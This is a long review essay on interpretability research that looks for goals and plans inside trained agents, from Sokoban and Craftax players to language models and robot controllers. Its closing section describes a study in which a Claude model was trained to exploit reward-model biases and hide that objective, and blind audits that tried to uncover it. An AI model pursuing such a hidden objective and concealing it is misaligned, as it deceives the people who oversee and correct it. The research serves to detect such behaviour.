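The best layer for reading a plan was sometimes different from the best layer for changing it. Bush and colleagues trained a version of the agent with nine layers and one tick per move. Its box routes were slightly easier to decode in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing them worked much better in layer 6. The network may finalize the routes in layer 6 and only carry them forward in later layers.

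### A target that is hard to steer

Taufeeque and colleagues had used similar probes in 2024 on an agent they trained themselves. They also trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. For each probe, they edited the activations until the probe predicted something else, then checked whether the agent did that instead. The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked.

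| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 0.86 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target to fill is the closest counterpart to the mouse's cheese, and editing the network's representation of it rarely changed what the agent did. The network may plan the boxes' routes first, so that the next target follows from them. But the probe had a low F1 score of 0.54, so it may have missed a better representation of the target.

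Even the box edits failed when they would have made the agent push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target. In a nearly empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for the first four steps. The agent followed it for those steps, then switched to a simpler route to the target once the editing stopped. Wentworth had predicted the same result for an editor who overwrites a subgoal by mistake.

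### How the network builds the map

Later work on the same agent didn't use probes. In 2024, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on it and found features for the agent's next move, but single channels matched the four moves better. For their 2025 paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they examined all 96 channels by hand. They found 20 that mark where a box will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent and 29 that combine directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover later ones. If two boxes are going to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

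The researchers then worked out how a plan develops by examining the kernels, the small grids of weights that the network uses to compute each activation from those around it.

1. *Starting.* The kernels that process the picture activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.

2. *Extending.* Other kernels copy an arrow to the next square. If the channel for "push right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the square to the right and a backward kernel on the square to the left. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.

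3. *Stopping and backtracking.* Walls put negative numbers into the path channels. The same extending kernels spread these back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another route develop.

4. *Choosing.* Where two short-term arrows compete for one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

A made-up example shows how a small lead can settle the choice. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and at every tick each adds half of its own activation and subtracts half of the other's. The pair goes from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.45), then (0.75, 0.35), then (0.95, 0.15), so the gap doubles at each tick. The real network's equations are more complicated, but its kernels also make each direction strengthen itself and suppress the other.

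Taufeeque and colleagues tested the parts of this account separately. To test the choosing step, they built a level with two equally good routes and cut the kernels connecting "down" and "right". Both routes then stayed active. To test backtracking, they searched 512 levels for squares where an arrow suddenly weakened after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the weakening 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

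They also used the account to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the arrows faded before they could connect a box to a distant target. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and update the path by 1.2 fixed this in some cases. The agent could then solve a zigzag puzzle of 25 by 25 squares, where its previous limit was 15 by 15. A larger factor could trap it on a wrong path.

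### How much of the behaviour this explains

An ablation comes closest to an overall measure. At each step, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the step before, but let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%. So most of the stored information that matters is in the path channels. The ablation does not test whether the researchers correctly described how the network uses that information.

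Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe, a difference within the margin of error. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, which the movement results support better than the box results.

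The account leaves out some important behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. A stricter test would be to write the account as a program and count how often the program picks the same move as the network.

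The main structures reappeared in four more networks the team trained from different random starting points, and Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a Sokoban agent without memory. But a route is unusually easy to find in a network whose channels line up with the board. Similar probing failed to find a goal in a survival-game agent, although researchers have decoded plans from a language model.

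### Why rewriting the plan leaves the objective alone

In all of the steering tests, the agent kept trying to put boxes on targets. Bush and colleagues counted a test as successful only if the agent solved the level. The arrows represent how a box will reach a target, but no single arrow or channel gives the agent the goal of putting it there. As far as the researchers can tell, the objective lies in the weights of the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets, those that join the paths, and those that stop them on arrival. These weights are the same in every level, so there is no obvious variable that an editor could change to give the agent a new goal.

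Another experiment by Bush and colleagues supports this reading. They showed the network boards without the agent, so no move could have any effect. The network still drew routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels it later erased them. It appears to build plans by a fixed rule of connecting boxes to targets, even when doing so cannot help.

Eight of the channels mainly mark where the targets are. Writing a false target into them might lead the agent to push a box there, much as a false cheese signal redirected the mouse, but the agent's objective would still be to put boxes on targets. To change that objective, an editor could try altering the weights so that paths started from blue squares instead of targets. The agent might then take boxes to blue squares in every level. The kernels that extend paths could probably do so from either kind of square, so part of the agent's skill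 is general in the way that Wentworth hoped. But the editor could still choose only among goals of the form "boxes on squares of this kind". *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports a similar limit in a simpler network, which could connect any two points in a maze but could optimise for little else.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues an objective through its own internal reasoning, and that the path channels resemble a learned value function. Targets add positive activation to a path, obstacles add negative activation, and the agent takes the path with the highest activation. They concede that these activations do not track reward. The agent loses reward with every step, yet a long path does not have a lower activation than a short one.

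They demonstrated this by starting the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The agent chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more and the shorter needed two. The agent normally takes short routes because they are completed sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Someone inferring its objective from ordinary play would therefore include a preference for short routes, but the path channels do not represent that preference.

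Whether this makes the agent a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicit its objective has to be. It builds alternative routes, drops those that fail and keeps one that works, which is a kind of search. But it does not seem to score finished plans against a separate standard. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an article about the 2024 study, cautions that the agent may not behave as a utility maximiser even though its behaviour looks like optimisation. In their slides for a 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to be able to tell whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is. They have learned far more about how this agent optimises than about how it represents a goal.

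This is partly because all of the Sokoban agents in these studies learned the same task, which left the researchers no difference in objectives to trace. They could train a second agent of the same design to keep boxes off the targets, then look for the weights that distinguish it from the original.

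## A survival-game agent in which no goal was found

A Sokoban agent has only one task, so its network has little need to represent an objective separately from the skill of pushing boxes. A separate representation might be necessary in an agent with many possible goals. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) looked for one in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to stay alive, fight monsters, gather materials and craft tools, and it earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement on a list. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

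The author chose Craftax because survival, combat and navigation are useful for almost any goal in the game. Training might therefore favour a general ability that someone could direct at different goals by editing the network, as Wentworth's proposal requires. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has about 5 million parameters and takes a record of its recent observations as input. The author trained it for 1 billion steps.

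### Four guesses at a target

The author trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation did just as well. The observation includes the player's inventory, which often makes the next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors also did not change what it pursued.

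The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals in its activations, but the probe comparison is weak support for this. In Sokoban, probes on the activations are much more accurate than probes on the observation. In Craftax, the observation is nearly enough to predict the answer, so probes on the activations can't do much better. Suppose the agent headed for wood exactly when it had none, and the network had a unit that switched on exactly when the agent was heading for wood. Probes on the unit and on the inventory would both be perfect, so comparing them would not reveal the unit, even though it was what the author was looking for.

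The author also writes that the activations hold no more information about goals than the observation does. But activations can never hold more information than the network's inputs. They can only make some of it easier to extract, or preserve something from an earlier observation. A better test would collect moments when the current observation was the same but the agent went on to do different things. A probe on that observation could only guess what the agent would do, but a probe on the activations might detect a decision made several steps earlier, such as to fetch iron.

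The failed steering is better evidence, because steering tests what the agent uses. But the author gives no figures for it, such as the number of layers or steering strengths tested. Steering with probes can also fail in an agent that does plan. For example, most edits to the Sokoban agent's next target failed.

A linear probe can also miss a target that the network stores nonlinearly. For example, two units might each be either +1 or −1, with matching signs meaning "coal" and opposite signs meaning "iron". No weighted sum of the two units classifies all four combinations correctly, but later layers could easily distinguish coal from iron. All four of the author's guesses were things that change from moment to moment, so the probes did not test for a standing objective.

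### Copying a goal from one agent to another

A standing objective could lie in the network's weights, as it seems to in the Sokoban agent. For example, an agent might score each action by adding 2 if it leads towards coal and 1 if it leads towards a cow. Its activations would show whether coal or a cow was nearby, while the 2 and the 1 would be weights, which stay the same in every situation. If someone changed the 1 to a 3, the agent would go to the cow whenever it had to choose between them.

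To look for such "goal weights", the author used a technique called grafting:

1. Train the finished agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example only for killing cows. A heavy penalty on changes to the weights keeps most of them close to their old values.

2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy the most-changed ones into the original agent.

3. Measure how much of the new reward the original agent now earns, averaged over 1,000 games.

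For each weight, the second step computes

grafted = original + m × (fine-tuned − original),

where m is 1 if the weight is among those copied and 0 if it is not.

The author did this for twelve rewards: killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or on lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one. The author also copied the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. In most cases the agent then pursued both rewards.

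The author interprets these results as evidence that the agent has goal-specific reflexes rather than a general planner that could be redirected. On this view, the graft for coal strengthens habits that help the agent gather coal when conditions are right, much as shard theory would suggest.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine coal, and must then bring the coal and some wood to a crafting table to make a torch. The original agent had already earned rewards for making tools and gathering materials, so the graft may only have had to strengthen the last step. A direct test would be to block the usual route to coal and check whether the torch-making agent finds another that it had never needed before.

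The scores also measure only the new reward, so they don't show whether an agent that kills more cows has given up its old aims or has kept them and picked up a new habit.

### Retargeting or compact retraining?

Retargeting is meant to avoid retraining, but each of these grafts began with 50 million steps of training on the new reward, a twentieth of the agent's original training. Grafting then showed that only a small part of the result had to be copied. The author had no way to write the cow weights by hand, or to work out from the cow and zombie weights what would make the agent pursue something else, so the method is a compact form of retraining. The double grafts come closer to retargeting because they produced a combination that no fine-tuning run had rewarded, but both parts still came from training.

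The penalty may have produced the small number of weights, so that number doesn't show that the author found where the agent stores its goals. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a language model on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Copying about 0.01% of the fine-tuned model's weights into the original model recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. When they switched to AdamW, a popular training algorithm, no such small set of weights worked well until they added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

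A simple example shows why such a penalty concentrates the change. Suppose the agent will hunt cows if some score rises by 2. Raising weight A by 1 adds 2 to the score, while raising weight B by 1 adds only 1. If the penalty is the sum of the changes, it is 1 for changing A alone, 2 for changing B alone, and something in between for any mixture. Training will therefore change only A, but this does not show that the original agent used A to represent a goal.

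A tiny change can also have a large effect by drawing on abilities that a network already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers. Each number adjusts many weights at once through fixed matrices, so the training changed far more than 13 weights. Still, 13 numbers could not contain mathematical ability or the aim of answering correctly. Some of the gain may be superficial, because in a second set of experiments the model scored 88% on the same benchmark before this training and 92% after it.

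The author's best argument that the weights belong to particular goals is that many of the most-changed weights were the same in all five fine-tuning runs for each reward. The runs used different random seeds for the game. If the weights were chosen at random, almost none would appear in all five runs.

However, random choice is too easy a baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of one language model, further trained with different data, algorithms and random seeds. Of the weights that changed in the first version, 59% also changed in the second, compared with the 23% expected by chance. Some of a network's weights seem to change whatever it is trained to do next.

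The Craftax paper therefore needs to show that two runs with the same reward share more weights than two runs with different rewards. The published figures do not allow this comparison, because they give the overlap across all five runs for the same reward but only across pairs for different rewards. Among those pairs, the weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as one would expect if the weights were related to the task. But the shared weights could be for fighting well, which is a skill and not a goal.

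Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changed weights were scattered across nearly all of a model's weight matrices. So even when few weights change, they may not be in one part of the network that someone editing it could treat as the goal's location.

### Agents with a known answer

When a search for a goal fails, the method may be poor or the agent may have no such goal. Researchers could tell these explanations apart if they first tested the method on an agent whose goal they knew.

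Garriga-Alonso's team at FAR.AI started with toy models that contained a known representation of reward, which they used to test whether probes could find it. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023), Garriga-Alonso said the team very easily found how the first models planned, but he came to think the models were unrealistic. A probe that works on a goal cleanly built into a model may not work on whatever training produces.

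The team then studied networks that had learned their own methods. According to the AXRP interview, one was a maze solver that filled in dead ends. It treated any open square with walls on three sides as another wall, and repeated this until only the path to the goal was left. The method works only in mazes without loops, and Garriga-Alonso thought it too specialised to reveal much about planning in general. The team moved on to Sokoban, where boxes and walls can be arranged in far more ways than a network could represent at once.

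Garriga-Alonso had hoped to find the scores that a planner gives to possible futures. Researchers could have looked for these scores without understanding how the network represented the futures, and might then have set the scores to zero to stop the agent from pursuing long-term goals. By the time of the interview, Garriga-Alonso thought this picture of planning was probably wrong.

The Sokoban agent does not fit it well. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network's separate estimate of future reward probably comes from counting the active squares in its plan. If so, the network calculates this estimate from a plan it has already made and does not use the estimate to choose between plans.

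When the team moved to a trained network, they also no longer knew what a probe should find. They knew the reward used to train the Sokoban agent, but the path channels ignored the cost of each step, so a probe that found no step cost there would have been correct.

Another design keeps the training natural and controls how two versions of an agent differ. A researcher trained a small network to collect keys on a 4-by-4 grid with a moving obstacle. The grid always had one blue key, one purple key and one key of another colour. Training alternated many times between two kinds of phase. In the first kind, the blue key earned a reward close to 1 and the others earned 0.1, while in the second, the purple key earned the high reward. The researcher saved a copy of the network at the end of each phase.

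The agent's observations don't show which key currently earns more, so a blue-key copy and a purple-key copy must differ in their weights. By the end of a phase, the agents typically averaged a reward of 0.90–0.95 on either task, with similar results across ten random seeds. A new network could not learn either task within a single phase, so the agents must have kept something useful to both tasks after each switch.

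The researcher takes this as a sign that the network keeps its goal in a separate module, but the shared skills could survive without one. The network could still recognise keys and avoid the obstacle even if many weights throughout it shifted to favour a different colour.

The saved copies can be used to check whether the supposed goal module holds the agent's goal. Moving the module from a blue-key copy into a purple-key copy should make the second agent start collecting blue keys and still avoid the obstacle. A harder test would be to edit the module so that the agent collected yellow keys, which had never earned the high reward. Passing that test would be retargeting, whereas the Craftax grafts needed a new round of training for each reward. The researcher proposed both tests but had so far trained the agents without beginning to search the saved copies for a goal.

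## Language-model agents, sequence models and robot controllers

The game-playing agents had to learn what to pursue from rewards, but language-model agents and robots that take typed commands receive their goals in words. This makes the goal easier to decode, because the researcher knows what it should be and the network has just processed it. But a successful probe is less informative, because it may recover the instruction even when the network is about to do something else.

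### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. At each step, the prompt contained the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and an instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote some reasoning and then named a move. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the three tokens just before the reasoning and the three just after it. The tokens before the reasoning are formatting markers, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier in the prompt.

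The researchers trained a probe to classify one map square at a time as wall, open, agent or goal, given the activations and the square's coordinates. Repeating this for every square produces a whole map. A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and did best on 11-by-11 grids, with 75.7%. It spread the agent and the goal over several squares each. When the researchers kept only the most likely square for each, that square was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

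A linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly on the 11-by-11 grids, and the researchers infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The comparison doesn't support this, because their linear probe could not have located a goal however the model encoded it. Its score for "goal" at the square (x, y) is

w·h + ax + by + c,

where h is the vector of activations. Going from one square to another changes only ax + by, which is the same in every maze. The activations can raise the score for "goal" everywhere at once, but not at one square in one maze and a different square in the next. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone.

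The 70% also needs a baseline. If every grid has a border of wall, as the example in the prompt does, 40 of the 121 squares on an 11-by-11 grid are wall in every maze, and a probe can learn them from the coordinates. Running the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of the rest depends on what the model has learned.

After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that by then the activations contain less information about the layout and more about the next move.

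### Wrong map or weak pursuit?

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded map to try to distinguish bad moves caused by a wrong picture of the maze from those caused by weak pursuit of the goal. At each step, they worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct and compared them with the model's move.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. That share ranged from 37% in mazes with the most walls to 88% in sparse ones. The researchers conclude that many failures come from the agent's inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

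However, the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87% on average. One can also work out from the published figures how the model moved when the two maps disagreed.

| Grid size | Moves optimal only on the real grid | Moves optimal only on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 by 7 | about 8.6% | about 1.3% |
| 15 by 15 | about 13% | about 13% |

If the model acted on the decoded map, the right-hand column should be much larger than the other. On small grids it is far smaller, so most of the disagreements there probably come from errors in the probe. On large grids the two maps do equally well, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation but does not establish it.

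Arghal and colleagues also blame the decoding, because picking one square for the agent and one for the goal discards the map's uncertainty about their positions. When they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But considering more positions gives every move more chances to count as optimal. To tell whether the model's uncertainty explains the improvement, they would need to test whether using the same number of random positions near the true ones helps as much.

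### Decoding the plan and trying to change the goal

The researchers also trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves, all at once, from the same activations. Using activations from after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using those from before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. The activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting longer plans. Using them, the transformer got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

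Guessing is easy to beat, because routes contain straight runs and a decoder would only need to know the rough direction of the goal. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen its move, so a decoder that is right two-thirds of the time misses many decisions the model has already made. This result falls far short of the map of arrows in the Sokoban agent, which researchers could read square by square and rewrite.

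To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent and had no optimal first move in common. They patched activations from one maze into the other. Patching all the layers at once changed the model's move, but patching a single layer never did in 456 attempts, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens where the probes had worked.

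That success is weak evidence about where the goal is. Overwriting every layer at the grid's tokens amounts to putting a different maze in the prompt, and overwriting every layer at the last token before the answer amounts to copying a finished decision. The failures are also hard to interpret, because later tokens can still attend to the grid through the layers that the researchers did not overwrite. The causal role of the decoded map is therefore still unknown, as the researchers acknowledge.

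A model's map of the grid may affect its moves partly through its written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which also used a grid world, found that replacing the start of a model's reasoning, or inserting a suggested action into it, strongly affected which move the model preferred. When the model corrected its stated picture of the grid around the time it settled on a move, its preferred move rarely changed with the correction.

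The model sometimes went out of its way for a useless key, which is the best hint in this work of an aim that didn't come from the instruction. Arghal and colleagues also built mazes with two equally short routes and put a key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers conjecture that the model's associations with keys from training compete with the goal in the prompt. Their map probes could not have detected this competition, because they had no label for a key and the goal they located was the square marked G, which is in the same place whether or not the model is drawn to something else.

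### Subgoals that nobody labelled

Language models learn by predicting text, and a model can predict text more easily if it represents what the writer wants. Such a model could represent a goal that it does not have itself. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that language models represent the goal of a message's sender more reliably than they act on it.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained small networks from scratch to predict the actions of other agents, which were visiting coloured squares in a set order. Each task was a sequence of subgoals. The grid-world version had four possible subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in turn. The goal never appeared in words, and the networks received only the agents' observations and actions, without rewards or subgoal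 labels. In a second version, the agent was a simulated four-legged robot.

Linear probes on the grid-world network identified the demonstrator's current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The probes could not be right every time, because the first few moves towards a new subgoal may not reveal which one it is. They assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the demonstrator moved further towards it.

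The researchers then turned the predictor into an agent. They froze its parameters and inserted a matrix U for each subgoal at one layer, where it changed the residual stream e to

e + Ue.

They trained each matrix to make the network imitate demonstrators pursuing one subgoal. Switching between matrices at the right moments let the network complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training, with a high success rate.

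The edit worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in much later layers. Converting a subgoal into individual moves takes several layers, so an edit close to the output comes too late. Bush and colleagues had found a similar difference between layers in one of their Sokoban agents.

The researchers trained each matrix on examples of its subgoal, so some of the skill could lie in the matrix, as with the grafts in Craftax. A second experiment, which used no labels, gives stronger evidence that the network already contained the subgoals. In it, a separate network that Kobayashi and colleagues call a metacontroller had to find useful matrices itself.

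1. It processes a whole recording, including what happens later, and at each step proposes a code of eight numbers.

2. A switch β, between 0 and 1, decides how much of the proposal to accept: new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × old code. At 0 the old code stays in force, and at 1 the proposal replaces it.

3. A small decoder converts the code into a matrix U, which edits the frozen network as before.

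Training favoured codes that improved prediction of the demonstrator's next action and penalised codes that carried a lot of information. The metacontroller received no information about when one subgoal ended and the next began, yet its switch came to stay near 0 and jump to nearly 1 just as the demonstrator moved on. When the researchers trained the base network alongside the metacontroller instead of freezing it, the switch usually fired once at the start and never again. Ordinary next-action training had evidently organised the frozen network's activations around the subgoals.

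The codes had a modest effect on the robot's target. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that had been active when the robot reached the blue square, then forced one on the robot partway through other runs. This raised the share of runs in which it reached blue from 23% to 36%, sometimes by making it turn back from another square. For a pair of squares that never followed each other in training, the right code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. The robot still usually failed to reach the chosen square in both tests, though the researchers point out that they took the codes from noisy samples in other layouts.

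Reinforcement learning made much better use of the codes. On the hardest tasks, the network produced a successful sequence only about once in a million attempts when it chose one action at a time, too rarely to learn from. When the researchers trained a small policy to choose codes instead, it learned the tasks. The reward shaped only the module that picks the codes, so the part that selects targets is separate from the part that reaches them. Engineers built this division into the agent, whereas Wentworth hoped to find one inside trained networks. The available targets are still the ones the demonstrators had.

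### Reading a mug's position and moving the mug

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction a probe reads is also the direction that moves the robot. They used OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a robot arm, in a simulated task of putting a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. The model's last part, the action head, converts the final layer's activations into a series of eight short movements.

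A simple controller shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose that activation z₁ records the mug's current height and z₂ the height it should reach, and that the head computes

upward movement = 0.5 × (z₂ − z₁).

A probe can read the mug's height perfectly from z₁. But if an experimenter raises z₁ by 1 to make the mug go up, the movement falls by 0.5 and the mug goes down, because the controller responds as if the mug were higher than it is. To raise the mug, she has to lower z₁ or raise z₂. The most efficient direction is (−1, 1), which she can find only by taking the head into account.

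Jeong and colleagues did this with the chain rule. They trained a probe to predict how a given series of movements would change a quantity such as the mug's height. This gives a vector g, the effect on the quantity of each feature of the movements. They then measured a matrix J, which records how much each activation changes each of those features when it passes through the head. The steering direction is

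v = Jᵀg.

They compared this direction with g's probe used without the head, with an ordinary probe for the quantity's current value, and with random directions. Each number in the table is the median difference, in millimetres, between pushing the activations forwards and backwards by 4% of their length. Positive numbers mean the quantity moved the intended way.

| Intended change | Probe and head | Probe without the head | Current-value probe | Random |
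| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the gripper | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Raise the white mug | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Raise the yellow-and-white mug | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Bring the white mug nearer its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Bring the yellow-and-white mug nearer its plate | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Bring the gripper nearer the white mug | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
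| Bring the gripper nearer the yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The direction that took account of the head worked at 138 of 140 test positions and did about as well as one the researchers computed with the simulator. Steering along the current-value probe's direction had the wrong effect in four of the seven cases, as in the simple controller. Steering along an ordinary probe's direction can therefore do the opposite of what the label suggests, even when the probe is accurate and the network uses the information the probe reads.

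These edits came after nearly all of the model's computation, so they are closer to adjusting a movement than to changing a goal. When Jeong and colleagues steered continuously for 2.4 seconds, the gripper ended 9 centimetres from the white mug with a push towards it, 11.8 with no push and 20 with a push away. Pushing towards the yellow-and-white mug reduced the distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 centimetres, but the arm was still heading for the white mug, its first target under the instruction.

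### Robots that encode an instruction and do not follow it

A robot that reaches for the white mug may be following the instruction or repeating what it always did in that kitchen. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, distinguished these two cases by keeping the scene the same and naming a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four robot models went for the object usually paired with the scene in 86.5–98.3% of trials, and for the named object in 0.5–13.0%. With a real arm, two of the models went for the usual object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

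The simulated tests used only objects that had appeared in training, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the result. The robots skilfully fetched the wrong object, which looks like goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' looser definition.

Linear probes on two of the models identified the newly named object almost perfectly, but Jiang and colleagues trained the probes on activations at the instruction's own tokens. A probe there is almost bound to find "BBQ sauce" when the instruction contains those words. Probing the tokens from which the model computes its movements would be a harder test of whether information from the instruction had reached them.

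The models made some use of language. In the set of tasks where the scene makes the object obvious, replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success rate of one model, π0.5, from 98.2% to 64.9%. In another set, where the scene leaves more than one task possible, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same pattern across several models and concluded that language matters mainly when the picture leaves the task unclear. The meaning of the words seems to matter less, since π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 trials when they told it not to.

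Training gives such models little reason to depend on the instruction. If each scene nearly always comes with the same task, a policy that relies on the scene does almost as well in training as one that follows the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from images alone. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for a version that had the instructions. Jiang and colleagues found signs of reliance on the scene in π0.5's activations. Before the final training on robot tasks, its activations for different instructions clustered by the object named. Afterwards, in the middle layers, they clustered by scene, although probes could still recover the object.

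Overwriting activations can make the robot do a different task without necessarily giving it a different goal. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while the model was given a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 centimetres from its recorded position, and in all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, even if there was nothing there to grasp.

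They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. However, they inserted the activations into the last two of the 18 layers that produce the movements, which left almost no computation to adapt the movements to the new scene. Replaying late activations would reproduce the old movements even in a model that had worked them out from the object's position. By contrast, the Heist agent used the picture to find the green key when the constant added to its network made it pursue that key. Another of their edits comes closer to selecting a goal. When the models received no instruction, changing the activations at the positions it would have occupied restored the right task in four of the five models, while random edits of the same kind did not.

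In all of these experiments, the decoded goal came from the prompt or the demonstrators' behaviour, so a probe that finds it shows only that the information reached the activations. Researchers could look for what a model is disposed to pursue by training probes on the trials in which a robot reached for an object nobody had named, or on the mazes in which the language model went for the key, and testing whether the activations predicted the choice better than the scene did. An objective that appears nowhere in the prompt makes a cleaner test, and researchers have deliberately trained some language models to have one.

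## Language models trained to have a hidden objective

The best-known example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 to write whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Developers train chatbots to get high scores from it, so a chatbot can score higher by exploiting the reward model's mistakes than by giving better answers.

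### Planting the objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was first trained on documents about a fictional study, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The study listed 52 invented biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

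The five remaining biases help show whether a model is after high scores or has only picked up 47 habits, since only a model after high scores would have a reason to act on them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on a copy they built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more biases, and it then exploited the five held-out biases more often as well. A version that learned only by imitating high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way, although it had read the same documents. So reading about the biases does not explain the result, and the first version seems to have learned something more general than a list of habits.

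Before the Llama model was trained to conceal its objective, it could describe what it was doing. When a user asked about its odd way of writing probabilities, it attributed the habit to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After this training, it almost never disclosed the objective, even when the questioner already knew about it.

### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams of researchers who did not know what it had learned. Three teams could inspect the model's activations and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams had access to both the activations and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

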